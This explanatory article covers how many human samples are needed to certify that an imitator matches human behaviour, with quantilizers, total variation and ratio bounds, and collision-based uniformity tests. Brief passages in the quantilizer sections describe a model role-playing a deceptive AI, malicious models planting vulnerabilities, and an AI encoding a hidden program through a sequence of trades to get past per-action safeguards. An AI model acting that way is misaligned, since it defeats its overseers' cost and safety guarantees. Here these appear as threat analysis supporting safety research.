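# How many samples it takes to certify that an imitator matches human behavior

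## What it means to test an imitator against human behavior

Distribution testing, a branch of theoretical computer science and statistics, studies how many random observations are needed to decide whether the process behind them follows a stated pattern or is far from following it. According to Canonne's *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* (2022), the first paper to study such questions for their own sake was *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* by Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010), which first appeared in 2000. Statisticians had been testing hypotheses for a century by then, but their theory mostly describes what happens as the number of observations grows without limit. Canonne (2020) notes in *A Survey on Distribution Testing* that this description generally holds only once the observations outnumber the possible outcomes. Distribution testing instead deals with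 cases where there are few observations and a great many possible outcomes.

Suppose developers train an AI system to imitate people, using records of what people did. They want to rely on the model behaving like people, because if people seldom do anything disastrous, a faithful copy should seldom do so either. One proposed design, the quantilizer, relies on the copy in the same way when it picks at random from the best fraction of the actions a person might take. The developers have the records and the model, and they need to know how much data would show that the two match.

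In a given situation, the human distribution H gives the true probability H(a) that the people being imitated take action a. The imitator M is a learned model of H, and it assigns probability M(a) to the same action. Developers can't observe H directly, but they can collect samples from it, which are records of single choices. The theory assumes that each sample is an independent draw from the same H. Real records fall somewhat short of this, because one person's decisions resemble one another and habits drift over the years. Human data is scarce, whereas developers can sample from M as often as their computing budget allows, and with many models they can also read off the probability of any given action.

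The scarcity depends on the domain size n, the number of possible actions or outcomes. The calculations from here on use two examples. In the first, a person chooses from a menu of one million actions, so n = 10^6. In the second, a person writes a 20-word reply from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Each position can hold any of the 10,000 words, whatever came before it, so there are (10^4)^20 = 10^80 possible replies. Each additional word multiplies n by 10,000.

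A large company might well see every item on the menu chosen at least once, but it could not see every possible reply. If a billion people each wrote one reply every second for a century, they would produce about 3 × 10^18 replies, less than one in 10^61 of the 10^80 possible strings. Most of these strings are gibberish that nobody would send, and testing would be easier if the tester could assume this. The general theory does not include that assumption, so n counts every outcome that the tester cannot rule out beforehand.

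### Total variation distance

"Match" needs a measure of mismatch, and the standard one is the total variation distance. It is half the sum, over all actions, of the gap between the two probabilities:

TV(H, M) = ½ · Σ |H(a) − M(a)|

The value runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when M does only things that people never do. For example, suppose a model imitates shop clerks who choose among three actions when a customer wants a refund but has no receipt.

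| Action | H | M | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant the refund | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Call the manager | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Refuse | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The gaps add up to 0.20, so the total variation distance is 0.10.

An equivalent definition is the largest difference between the probabilities that H and M give to any one event, where an event is any set of actions. For example, the event that the clerk does not simply grant the refund has probability 0.50 under H and 0.60 under M, a difference of 0.10, and no other event gives a larger one. The definitions agree because the set of all actions that are more likely under M than under H gives the largest difference. Each column sums to 1, so M's excess on those actions equals its shortfall on the rest, and each is half of the total absolute difference.

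The event version also describes how well someone can tell samples of two distributions apart. A distinguisher is a function that answers yes or no for each outcome, and its advantage is the gap between its rates of yes answers on the two distributions. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) describes total variation distance as the advantage of the best distinguisher when every such function is allowed. Canonne proves a lemma that limits how accurately anyone can name the source of a single sample. The probability of a false alarm (calling a human sample the imitator's) plus the probability of a miss (calling the imitator's sample human) is at least 1 − TV(H, M).

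In the shop, the rule with the lowest sum of error rates is to guess "imitator" whenever the clerk does not grant the refund. This rule is wrong on 50% of human samples and 40% of the imitator's, so its error rates sum to 0.90, which is 1 − 0.10.

This measure is useful in a safety argument because later processing of the actions cannot increase it. If H and M are within 0.10 of each other and their actions feed into the same environment, the probability of any consequence, however remote, differs by at most 0.10 between H and M. The guarantee limits the difference between the two probabilities but does not limit their ratio.

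### Testers and sample complexity

No amount of data can establish that the distance is exactly zero. *Lecture Notes for Testing Properties of Distributions* (Goldreich, 2016) explains that an unknown distribution may differ from the target by less than the sample can reveal. Suppose the developers have a million human samples, and M differs from H only because one hundred-millionth of the probability has moved from one action to another. The chance that this shift would change even one of the million records is at most one in a hundred, so the data would almost certainly look the same if M were perfect. More samples would reveal this shift, but a smaller one could still go undetected. A test is therefore required only to detect mismatches of at least a fixed distance ε.

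A tester is a procedure that takes in ε and a set of samples, answers "accept" or "reject", and meets two conditions:

- If M equals H, it accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- If the total variation distance between M and H is ε or more, it rejects with probability at least 2/3.

A tester errs if it rejects a perfect imitator (a Type I error) or accepts one that is at least ε away from human behavior (a Type II error). The Type II error is worse here because someone then deploys a model based on a false certificate. If the distance is strictly between 0 and ε, either answer counts as correct. Rejection is therefore evidence only that the imitator is imperfect, which its developers probably knew already. Acceptance is more informative because it is evidence that the distance is below ε.

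The success rate of 2/3 is a convention. It seems low for a safety certificate, but the developers can easily raise it by repeating the test on fresh samples and taking the majority verdict. Canonne calculates that 18 · ln(1/δ) repetitions, rounded up, reduce the probability of error to δ. Reducing it from one in three to one in a million takes 249 repetitions, whether there are three possible actions or 10^80 possible replies.

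The sample complexity of a testing problem is the smallest number of samples with which some tester meets both conditions on every allowed input. Researchers prove an upper bound by giving a particular test and showing that a certain number of samples is enough for it. They prove a lower bound by showing that no possible test can meet the conditions on every allowed input with fewer than some number of samples. Any test that uses fewer must fail more than a third of the time on some pair of distributions. It may work well on other pairs, but its users have no guarantee that theirs is one of them.

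One upper bound comes from estimating H directly. A tester records how often people take each action until the frequencies are within ε/2 of H, then compares them with M. Batu and colleagues call this the naive approach, and Canonne gives the number of samples it needs as on the order of n/ε². With ε = 0.1, that is 10^8 samples for the menu and 10^82 for the replies. These figures show only orders of magnitude, because they set to one a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Later figures for the running examples do the same wherever a theorem leaves its constants open.

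A lower bound has to cover every possible procedure, and the lemma about guessing from one sample provides most of the proof. Suppose that the true human distribution is one of two candidates: one equals M, so the tester should accept, and the other is ε away from M, so it should reject. The lemma applies to a whole batch of s samples if we count the batch as a single outcome. A valid tester errs with probability at most 1/3 under each candidate, so its two error probabilities sum to at most 2/3. By the lemma, the two distributions over batches must then be at least 1/3 apart in total variation distance. If they are closer than that, no tester that uses s samples can be valid.

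In the refund clerk example, the distance between batches grows at most in proportion to the number of samples s, so three samples leave the batches no more than 0.30 apart, and a valid test needs at least four. The true requirement is higher because the proportional estimate overstates the distance. For large domains, Canonne describes a stronger version of the same argument, which replaces the single distribution that the tester should reject with one picked at random from a large family. The tester doesn't know which member it faces, which makes its task harder and raises the bound.

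The number of samples needed also depends on what the tester can see and what it must accept. In identity testing, one distribution is fully known and the other is available only through samples. This fits an imitator that reports its probability for every action. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) describes identity testing as arguably the most fundamental problem in the field. Uniformity testing is the special case in which the known distribution gives every outcome the same probability. In closeness testing (or equivalence testing), both distributions are available only through samples, as they would be if M were a closed system that produced actions but no probabilities. A tolerant tester must accept any M within some small distance of H, while an ordinary tester need only accept a perfect match. Tolerance matters here because a model that learned from finite data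 is unlikely to match H perfectly. In *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017) consider tolerance one of the most interesting questions for practical testers because models are usually imperfect.

### Limits of information and limits of computing

All of these bounds count samples, not computing time. Canonne stresses that the definition of a tester does not limit running time, and that almost every lower bound in the field applies to testers with unlimited computing power. This is because the lemma holds for any function from batches of samples to verdicts, including functions that are too slow to compute in practice.

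Lower bounds on running time are usually less certain. Lance Fortnow, who co-wrote the closeness paper, explained why in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). Computer scientists lack the tools to prove strong unconditional lower bounds on the time that problems take, so they assume that certain problems are hard and derive the hardness of others from that. One assumption Fortnow listed was the strong exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to determine whether a logical formula can be true. He conceded that nobody could be completely confident in it, but did not expect anyone to disprove it soon.

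In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refuted both the ordinary exponential-time hypothesis and its strong version, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory, but the refutation still removes the premise of every lower bound that assumed either hypothesis. It does not affect the lower bounds of distribution testing, because they do not assume that any computation is hard.

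Having enough samples does not guarantee a practical test, however, because the test may also require a lot of computation. Some of the testers that Bun and colleagues construct need few samples but do not run efficiently.

In some versions of the problem, the only difficulty is computation. Batu and colleagues mention one that Sahai and Vadhan studied, in which two small circuits generate the distributions and the task is to decide whether their outputs are close or far apart. Anyone who has the circuits could, with enough computing time, run them on every input and tabulate both distributions exactly. There is no such circuit for human behavior, so a faster algorithm or a more capable AI system running the test would still have only the records to work from.

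## Why a quantilizer needs a bound on probability ratios

An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility will exploit whatever its utility function leaves out. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent asked to reduce cancer, which might do so by causing more of some other fatal illness. The announcement introduced a less extreme design, the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 while she was a research fellow at MIRI.

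A q-quantilizer starts from a base distribution p, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted process, such as human decision-making. It ranks the actions by expected utility and selects from the top down until the selected actions' base probabilities add up to q. Then it picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to its base probability. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best actions that together have 1% of the base probability, which need not be 1% of the actions. Out of a million actions, these could be one likely action or 900,000 unlikely ones.

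The quantilizer may include only part of the last action's base probability. If the best action has a base probability of 0.006 and the second best has 0.010, a 0.01-quantilizer includes all of the first but only 0.004 of the second, so it picks the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent comes to maximize utility over the actions with nonzero base probability.

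Language model developers use something close to this. In best-of-N sampling, a model drafts N responses, and a second model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, picks the one it scores highest. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes returning a random response from the top fraction of the drafts instead, to try to stop the system from finding responses that score well only because the scoring model is wrong about them. This rule has the form of a quantilizer, and with N drafts its output distribution is within a total variation distance of 1/N of an exact quantilizer's.

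### The limit on hidden costs

Suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a), zero or more, that the utility function omits. Let P(a) be the probability that the agent takes a. Taylor's conservative cost constraint limits the agent's expected cost to 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the costs are:

Σ P(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)·c(a), for every c ≥ 0

An agent that meets the constraint at q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and at q = 0.01 at most 100 times. Taylor proved that the constraint is equivalent to a cap on each action's probability:

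P(a) ≤ p(a)/q, for every action a

If the cap holds, multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions gives the cost constraint. Conversely, suppose the agent exceeds the cap on some action a\*, so that P(a\*) > p(a\*)/q. If p(a\*) is positive, consider a cost function that assigns 1/p(a\*) to a\* and 0 to every other action. The expected cost is 1 under the base distribution and P(a\*)/p(a\*) under the agent's, which is more than 1/q, so the agent violates the constraint. If p(a\*) is zero, assigning a cost of 1 to a\* instead also gives a violation, because the expected cost is zero under the base distribution and positive under the agent's.

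The proof depends on cost functions that single out one action. The constraint covers these functions because nobody knows which actions have the hidden cost. A weaker constraint, though, could cover only the cost functions that a program can learn.

The cap also explains why the best agent under the constraint is a quantilizer. An agent maximizes expected utility by putting as much probability as the cap allows on the best action, then on the second best, and so on until it has no probability left to assign. Each action gets 1/q times its base probability, so the agent runs out when the base probabilities of the chosen actions add up to q.

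Other ways of mixing imitation with optimization can do much worse. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers agents that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of utility and similarity to human behavior. If people take that action one time in a million, the agent's expected harm could be a million times theirs. If the actions form a continuum, so that each has a base probability of zero, the agent's expected harm has no limit relative to theirs.

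In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor had already used the largest probability ratio to measure danger. The example is a machine that studies burritos made by people and then assembles its own atom by atom. If b is the learned distribution of normal burritos and f is the distribution of burritos the machine makes, then the "bits of unnaturalness" of f are the largest value of log₂(f(a)/b(a)) over all burritos a. If f has k bits, its expected harm is at most 2^k times that of b. A 0.01-quantilizer has at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits.

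Information theorists call the same quantity, usually with a natural logarithm, the Rényi divergence of infinite order. In *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) calculate that restricting a distribution Q to a set A gives a divergence of −ln Q(A). If A has probability 0.01, the divergence is ln 100, because each action in A becomes exactly 100 times as likely.

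### Replacing people with an imitator

Since H is unknown, a real quantilizer has to use an imitator M as its base. Carey trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simple video games, and warned that the theoretical guarantee might not carry over, partly because the agents had only samples of human play. In all three games the quantilizers got better true scores than agents that maximized a flawed proxy for the score, but in two they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of those two was a pinball game, the only one of the three for which the theory gives a guarantee.

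For the guarantee to carry over, M must satisfy a condition of its own. The quantilizer's design ensures that P(a) ≤ M(a)/q. If M also meets the ratio bound K, so that M(a) ≤ K·H(a) for every action, then

P(a) ≤ (K/q)·H(a)

and the agent's expected cost is at most K/q times the human cost. With K = 2 and q = 0.01, it is at most 200 times the human cost.

The factor K/q cannot be reduced in general. Suppose M overestimates the probability of an action a\* by a factor of exactly K, M(a\*) is at most q, and the utility function ranks a\* first. The quantilizer then takes a\* with probability M(a\*)/q, which equals (K/q)·H(a\*). If all the hidden cost comes from a\*, the agent's expected cost is exactly K/q times the human's.

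Only overestimates by M do harm here. If M underestimates an action, the quantilizer's cap on that action falls, and if M gives it no probability, the quantilizer never takes it. This may make the agent less useful, but it cannot raise the expected cost by itself. Because probabilities sum to 1, underestimating some actions means overestimating others, but K limits the overestimate on any one action. For example, an imitator that omits half of human behavior and doubles the probability of everything else is a poor copy of H, with a total variation distance of 0.5, but its K is only 2.

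*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains that an imitator that doesn't know enough to rule out an action must give it some probability, even if people would never take it. H(a) is then zero while M(a) is positive, so no finite K satisfies M(a) ≤ K·H(a). This overestimate also undermines agents that rely on a small KL divergence from the imitator.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes how this might happen with a language model trained on human text. The developers ask it how a good and capable person would carry out a task, then keep only the best fraction q of its answers. As q falls, the selected answer becomes more likely to be something no person would have written, such as a plan from a deceptive AI that the model is role-playing.

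The records also have to come from the situation that the agent will face. *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a burrito machine that has studied only burritos from a time when cosmic rays had raised the level of radioactive carbon in food. Once the level drops, normal burritos no longer fit the learned distribution at all. Burritos full of tiny machines that filter out ordinary carbon do fit, because some of the examples had bits of tin foil in them and the system learned to allow metal. Taylor replied that such burritos would still be very unnatural. Armstrong agreed, but the learned distribution had ruled out the normal burritos and not these. A ratio bound against the old records would give little assurance here.

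Ratio bounds are easier to get when the probabilities on both sides are available. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes an algorithm that combines several models, an unknown few of which may be malicious. It draws a response from a randomly chosen model and is more likely to accept it if the other models also give it a high probability. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it declines to answer. For any set of unsafe responses, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest models, and the user chooses how many models to include in that average. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir consider this factor tolerable because a safe model should be extremely unlikely to produce the harms they have in mind, such as secretly planted vulnerabilities. The algorithm can enforce its bound because it has direct access to the models' probabilities. An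 imitator of humans can't be checked this way because people do not report their probabilities, and no number of samples can certify K in general.

### What total variation distance guarantees

A bound on total variation distance also gives a guarantee, as long as costs have a ceiling. Suppose every cost lies between 0 and 1. Replacing H with M raises the expected cost by Σ (M(a) − H(a))·c(a). This is largest when c(a) is 1 wherever M exceeds H and 0 elsewhere, and then it equals the total variation distance. So if M is within ε of H,

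expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (human cost + ε)/q

If catastrophic actions cost 1 and all others cost 0, the expected cost is just the probability of a catastrophe.

The error ε is now added to the expected cost of human behavior, whereas K multiplied that cost. If people cause a catastrophe one time in a billion, doubling that probability is harmless, but adding 0.01 makes it about ten million times as large. The quantilizer then multiplies the result by 1/q.

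Suppose q = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, and M is a perfect copy of H except that 1% of its probability has moved onto a catastrophic action that no person would take. The total variation distance is 0.01, so M is still within the allowed error, and an agent that imitated M would cause a catastrophe one time in a hundred. If the utility function ranks that action first, the best 1% of M's behavior is that action alone, so the quantilizer takes it every time. The formula gives the same probability, (0 + 0.01)/0.01 = 1.

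The utility function could plausibly favor the very action that M gets wrong, because utility functions tend to overrate some disastrous actions and a capable agent searches for whatever ranks highest. This is the reason for using a quantilizer.

The error could also be hard to notice. M could spread the 1% over 10,000 different catastrophic actions, giving each a probability of one in a million, which is the average for the menu. No single action would then look too common. Someone who recognized all 10,000 as catastrophic could remove them from the menu, but the cost guarantee is meant to cover harms that nobody has thought to exclude.

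Holding the risk to 10^-4 at q = 0.01 requires the human risk and ε to sum to at most 10^-6. Even if people never cause a catastrophe, ε can be no more than 10^-6. Estimating H directly for the menu would then take on the order of n/ε² = 10^18 human samples, ten billion times as many as for ε = 0.1.

A ratio bound allows M to be much less accurate on common actions than a bound on total variation distance would. If people cause a catastrophe with probability 10^-9 and K is 2, the quantilizer's risk at q = 0.01 is at most 2 × 10^-7. A bound on total variation distance would guarantee the same limit only if it kept M within 10^-9 of H.

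### Repeated actions

These bounds cover a single choice, but an agent makes many. Van Erven and Harremoës show that Rényi divergence adds up over independent draws. At infinite order, it is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, so these ratios multiply. An imitator that never overestimates an action's probability by more than 1% has K = 1.01. Over 1,000 actions, it can overestimate the probability of a particular sequence by a factor of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. A quantilizer that picks from the best 1% of whole sequences could then have up to 2.1 million times the human's cost. Similarly, if M can double the probability of the right word at each position in a 20-word reply, it can overestimate the probability of the whole reply by a factor of 2^20, or about a million.

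Total variation distances add across actions. If M is within 10^-6 of H on each action, its distribution over sequences of 1,000 actions is within 10^-3 of H's. A 0.01-quantilizer that picks among sequences could multiply that difference by 100, giving a 10% risk of catastrophe. Reducing the risk to 10^-4 for the whole sequence requires an ε of 10^-9 per action.

The agent might instead apply the quantilizer to each action separately, but the bound on the probability ratio then grows by a factor of 1/q with each action. In one of Taylor's examples, a player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, and the base distribution picks numbers uniformly. Over two rounds, a quantilizer with q = 1/8 that treats each round separately always names two numbers above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair one time in 64, so a hidden harm that occurs only with these pairs becomes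 64 times as likely. If the quantilizer picks from the best eighth of all pairs, the harm becomes only 8 times as likely.

The problem disappears if the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each action, because the factor then stays at 1/q however many actions there are. Taylor considered this assumption dangerous. Suppose an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution does each half the time. A computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The harm comes entirely from the sequence of trades, which the AI can use to spell out any program without making any single trade more than twice as likely as the base distribution does. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a similar limit, because its bounds apply to one prompt at a time and information can leak out over repeated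 calls.

### Unbounded costs and risky people

The total variation guarantee fails if costs have no ceiling. An error of ε on an action that costs C can add up to εC/q to the expected cost, so for any ε above zero, a large enough C makes the guarantee worthless. The ratio guarantee avoids this problem because Taylor's proof compares the agent's expected cost with the human one. That guarantee loses its value only if the human average is itself infinite or ruinous. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objected that the guarantee for quantilizers also disappears when an action's hidden cost has no upper limit, and its author agreed, but Taylor's proof does not assume any limit on the cost of a single action.

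Hidden benefits are a more serious difficulty, because the cost function is never negative and so counts harms without subtracting benefits. Taylor worried about butterfly effects, where making one burrito might change the course of history for better or worse. When people make burritos, the good and bad effects may roughly cancel out, but an agent with a single bit of unnaturalness could drop the half with good effects and keep the rest. Carey proves that when hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee. One can still count the harms alone, but the human cost is then already enormous, so a bound of K/q times that cost holds but is too large to be useful.

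The danger is greatest when the agent can predict the distant effects of its actions. If its ranking of actions is unrelated to those effects, the good and bad ones stay in roughly their original proportions. Taylor suggested limiting how far the agent's computations could exploit butterfly effects, but had no way to do so.

People can also be dangerous in ordinary ways. If they cause a disaster in one choice out of 10,000, a 0.01-quantilizer might cause one in 100, even with a perfect imitator. A developer could record only careful experts, but to keep the quantilizer's disaster rate to one in 10,000, the experts would have to keep their own below one in a million. Raising q to 0.5 would allow them a rate 50 times higher, but the quantilizer would then do little more than avoid the half of human behavior that it ranks lowest.

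## Testing human samples against an imitator whose probabilities are known

An imitator is easiest to test when its developers can compute M(a) for any action a, because they then need samples only from H. This is called identity testing. In its simplest case, uniformity testing, M(a) is 1/n for every action. The uniform case is useful even though we wouldn't expect people to choose evenly among a million actions, because a tester for it can be converted into one for any other known M. The uniform case is therefore as hard as any other, apart from a constant factor.

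### Counting collisions

A uniformity tester can count collisions, which are pairs of samples that show the same action, instead of estimating how likely each action is. According to Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016) in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, Goldreich and Ron proposed this method in 2000 to test a property of graphs.

Two samples from H both show action a with probability H(a)², so they collide with probability Σ H(a)². This sum has two parts:

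Σ H(a)² = 1/n + Σ (H(a) − 1/n)²

The second part is zero only if H is uniform, so any other H makes collisions more likely. If H is at least ε away from uniform, the absolute gaps |H(a) − 1/n| add up to at least 2ε. The sum of their squares is smallest when all n gaps equal 2ε/n, so it is at least 4ε²/n. The collision probability is therefore at least (1 + 4ε²)/n. With ε = 0.1, that is 4% higher than under the uniform distribution.

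A 4% difference is small, but m human samples form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of samples. For example, 100,000 samples from the menu of a million actions form about 5 billion pairs. The expected number of collisions is about 5,000 if H is uniform and at least 5,200 if H is 0.1 or more away from uniform. The standard deviation under the uniform distribution is about 71, so a tester that rejects counts above 5,100 will usually be right. With only 10,000 samples, the expected counts would be 50 and 52, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the test would barely distinguish the two cases.

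The same arithmetic explains the birthday problem. A group of 23 people contains 253 pairs, which is enough to make a shared birthday slightly more likely than not, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. With n equally likely outcomes, the first collision typically takes on the order of √n samples. For the menu, the chance of a collision reaches one half at about 1,200 samples.

Below this scale, even a large mismatch can go undetected. Suppose people choose evenly from only half of the menu, and the tester doesn't know which half. H is then 0.5 away from uniform. In a batch of 100 samples, the chance of any collision is about 1%, compared with 0.5% if people use the whole menu. If there is no collision and the half in use was itself picked at random, every list of 100 different actions is equally likely in both cases, so the list is no evidence for either. Any test of uniformity therefore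 needs on the order of √n samples, however large the mismatch it has to detect.

### Why no test can use far fewer samples

The birthday argument does not establish how the number of samples depends on ε. Paninski's *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* (2008) derives a stronger bound from the two-candidate argument, in which a valid tester can exist only if the two candidates' batches are at least 1/3 apart in total variation distance. One candidate for H is uniform, like M. The other is exactly ε away from uniform and must be chosen so that its batches are hard to tell from uniform ones.

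A single fixed H is a poor choice because the tester could know which actions were more likely than they should be. It could then count the samples that fell on those actions, and it would need only on the order of 1/ε² samples, or 100 for ε = 0.1, however many actions there were. So Paninski makes H random by dividing the n actions into n/2 pairs and flipping a fair coin for each pair to decide which action gets probability (1 + 2ε)/n and which gets (1 − 2ε)/n.

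The probabilities in each pair still sum to 2/n, so H is a proper distribution for any ε up to 1/2. All n gaps equal 2ε/n, and half their sum is ε. The coin flips can produce 2^(n/2) different distributions, and a valid tester must reject each of them with probability at least 2/3. It must therefore reject with at least that probability when the coin flips determine H and the samples are drawn from H.

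One sample from this random H carries no information, because either action in a pair is equally likely to be the favored one. Two samples from the same pair carry a little, because they show the same action with probability (1 + 4ε²)/2, compared with 1/2 if H is uniform. For ε = 0.1 this is 52% against 50%. Detecting such a small bias takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ cases where two samples fall in the same pair, and m samples produce about m²/n such cases. Setting m²/n equal to 1/ε⁴ gives m = √n/ε².

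This is only a heuristic, since a cleverer tester might use the batch in some other way. The full proof rules that out by bounding the distance between the distributions over whole batches. Let U be the distribution over batches of m samples when H is uniform, and let Q be the distribution over batches when the coin flips determine H. Write E for an average. The chi-squared divergence of Q from U is

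χ² = E[(Q(x)/U(x))²] − 1

where the average is over batches x drawn from U. It is zero when Q and U are identical. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total variation distance between them is at most ½·√χ², so a small χ² means that no tester can succeed.

For one set of coin flips z, let z(a) be +1 if a is the favored action in its pair and −1 if it is not. Action a is then 1 + 2ε·z(a) times as likely as under the uniform distribution. A batch of actions a₁, …, aₘ is more or less likely by the product of these factors, and Q averages that product over all possible coin flips:

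Q(x)/U(x) = E over z of (1 + 2ε·z(a₁)) · … · (1 + 2ε·z(aₘ))

The divergence contains the square of this average, which is the same as an average over two independent sets of coin flips, z and z′. Samples drawn from U are independent of one another, so for any given z and z′ the average over batches is the m-th power of an average over a single action:

E over a of (1 + 2ε·z(a))·(1 + 2ε·z′(a)) = 1 + 4ε²·T

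The terms that contain only z(a) or only z′(a) have vanished, because each pair has one +1 and one −1. T is the average of z(a)·z′(a), which equals the fraction of pairs on which the two sets of flips agree minus the fraction on which they disagree. Since 1 + t is never more than e^t,

1 + χ² = E[(1 + 4ε²T)^m] ≤ E[exp(4mε²T)]

T is the average of n/2 independent signs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The right-hand side is therefore a product of n/2 identical factors, one for each pair:

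E[exp(4mε²T)] = [½·exp(8mε²/n) + ½·exp(−8mε²/n)]^(n/2)

The expression in brackets has the form ½(e^t + e^(−t)), which is at most exp(t²/2). Substituting t = 8mε²/n gives

1 + χ² ≤ exp(16m²ε⁴/n)

Paninski's version lacks the factor of 16 because it measures distance by the full sum of the gaps, which is twice the total variation distance.

To put the batches 1/3 apart, χ² must be at least 4/9. This requires 16m²ε⁴/n to be at least ln(13/9), or about 0.37, so a valid tester needs

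m ≥ 0.15·√n/ε²

The proof doesn't use collisions or any other statistic, so it covers every procedure that takes m samples and gives a verdict. Canonne (2026) lists Le Cam's two-point method and Ingster's method among the few standard techniques for such proofs. Le Cam's method compares two fixed candidates, and Ingster's replaces one of them with a random mixture, as Paninski did.

A quantum computer would not help either. Canonne, Kothari and O'Donnell state in *Uniformity Testing When You Have the Source Code* that quantum algorithms cannot improve on order √n/ε² when they have only samples. Their faster algorithm needs to run the program that generates the samples both forwards and backwards, and there is no such program for human behavior.

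### Tests that reach the bound

Paninski also proposed a test that counts the actions appearing exactly once in the batch. It is meant for batches much smaller than the domain, because once every action has appeared several times, the count is zero whether or not H is uniform. Canonne and colleagues report that Paninski's proof later turned out to have a flaw, and that the tight dependence on ε was not established until *Optimal Testing for Properties of Distributions* (2015), by Acharya, Daskalakis and Kamath. That paper also reuses the paired distributions to prove its own lower bounds.

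It took even longer to establish how many samples the collision test needs. Goldreich and Ron proved that on the order of √n/ε⁴ samples are enough, which is 10^7 for the menu at ε = 0.1. Sixteen years later, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that √n/ε² is enough, up to a constant, for every ε. The older proof required the collision count to estimate the collision probability accurately for any H. The newer proof uses the fact that the count varies less when H is nearly uniform, which is when the test needs the most precision.

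So the bound is tight up to a constant, but constants can matter a great deal in practice. Converted to total variation distance, the 2016 theorem guarantees a success rate of 3/4 with 800·√n/ε² samples. For the menu that is 80 million, almost as many as the 10^8 for estimating H directly. The proof is much more cautious than the test requires. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives a formula for the smallest achievable error when n is large. If the two kinds of error are equally likely, it puts the probability of each at about

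Φ(−√2 · mε²/√n)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. By this formula a success rate of 3/4 on the menu takes about 48,000 samples, and 2/3 takes about 30,000, which is twice the lower bound of 0.15·√n/ε². With 100,000 samples each error has a probability of about 8%. Kipnis also finds that the best test relies on collisions when samples are sparse and behaves more like the classical chi-squared test when they are dense.

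Real imitators are not uniform, but developers who know M's probabilities can still use a uniformity test. The model of shop clerks grants a refund with probability 0.40, calls the manager with probability 0.35 and refuses with probability 0.25. The tester splits these actions into 8, 7 and 5 cells, respectively, and assigns each record of a human clerk's action at random to one of that action's cells. If people behave exactly like the model, each of the 20 cells has probability 0.05, so the tester can check the cells for uniformity. The real clerks grant refunds with probability 0.50, which gives each of the first eight cells probability 0.0625. The total variation distance from uniform over all 20 cells is 0.10, the same as between H and M.

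Most probabilities do not divide this evenly and must be rounded first. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* describes Goldreich's general version, which turns a test of any known M over n actions at distance ε into a uniformity test over 6n cells at distance ε/3. This multiplies √n/ε² by at most 22. Some imitators take fewer samples to test than the uniform one, but a guarantee for every M must also cover that case.

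### How much human data the examples need

With the constant set to one, testing the menu at ε = 0.1 takes √n/ε² = 1,000/0.01 = 10^5 samples. That is a thousandth of the number needed for direct estimation, and a company with a busy website could collect that many.

For the 20-word replies, √n is 10^40 and the requirement is 10^42 samples. Direct estimation needs 10^82, so testing halves the exponent of n, but it still requires far more data than exists. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the stock of public human text good enough to train AI systems on is about 300 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Even if every token were a whole word, this text would fill only 1.5 × 10^13 replies of 20 words, which is too few by a factor of about 7 × 10^28. The billion people writing one reply per second for a century would still fall short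 by a factor of more than 10^23.

The comparison also overstates how much of the text is usable. H describes what people do in one given situation, so the samples would all have to be replies to the same message. Almost none of the existing text meets that condition.

Each additional word in a reply multiplies √n, and so the number of samples needed, by 100. A test of five-word replies would take about 10^12 samples, which the stock of text could supply if all of it were relevant. Six-word replies would take about 10^14, twice what the stock could supply. Whether a test is possible at these lengths depends on the constant factors, but no plausible constant would make a test of 20-word replies possible.

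### The cost of more confidence

All of these figures are for a tester that is right with probability 2/3. Repeating the test and taking the majority verdict reduces the error probability δ, but it wastes samples: the 249 repetitions for δ = 10^-6 would use 2.5 × 10^7. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* proves that the best possible number is, up to a constant,

(√(n · ln(1/δ)) + ln(1/δ))/ε²

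For the menu this comes to about 3.7 × 10^5, less than four times the original figure. The second term is the number of samples needed to detect a coin with a bias of ε. It dominates only when ln(1/δ) exceeds n, which for the menu means an error probability below e^(−1,000,000).

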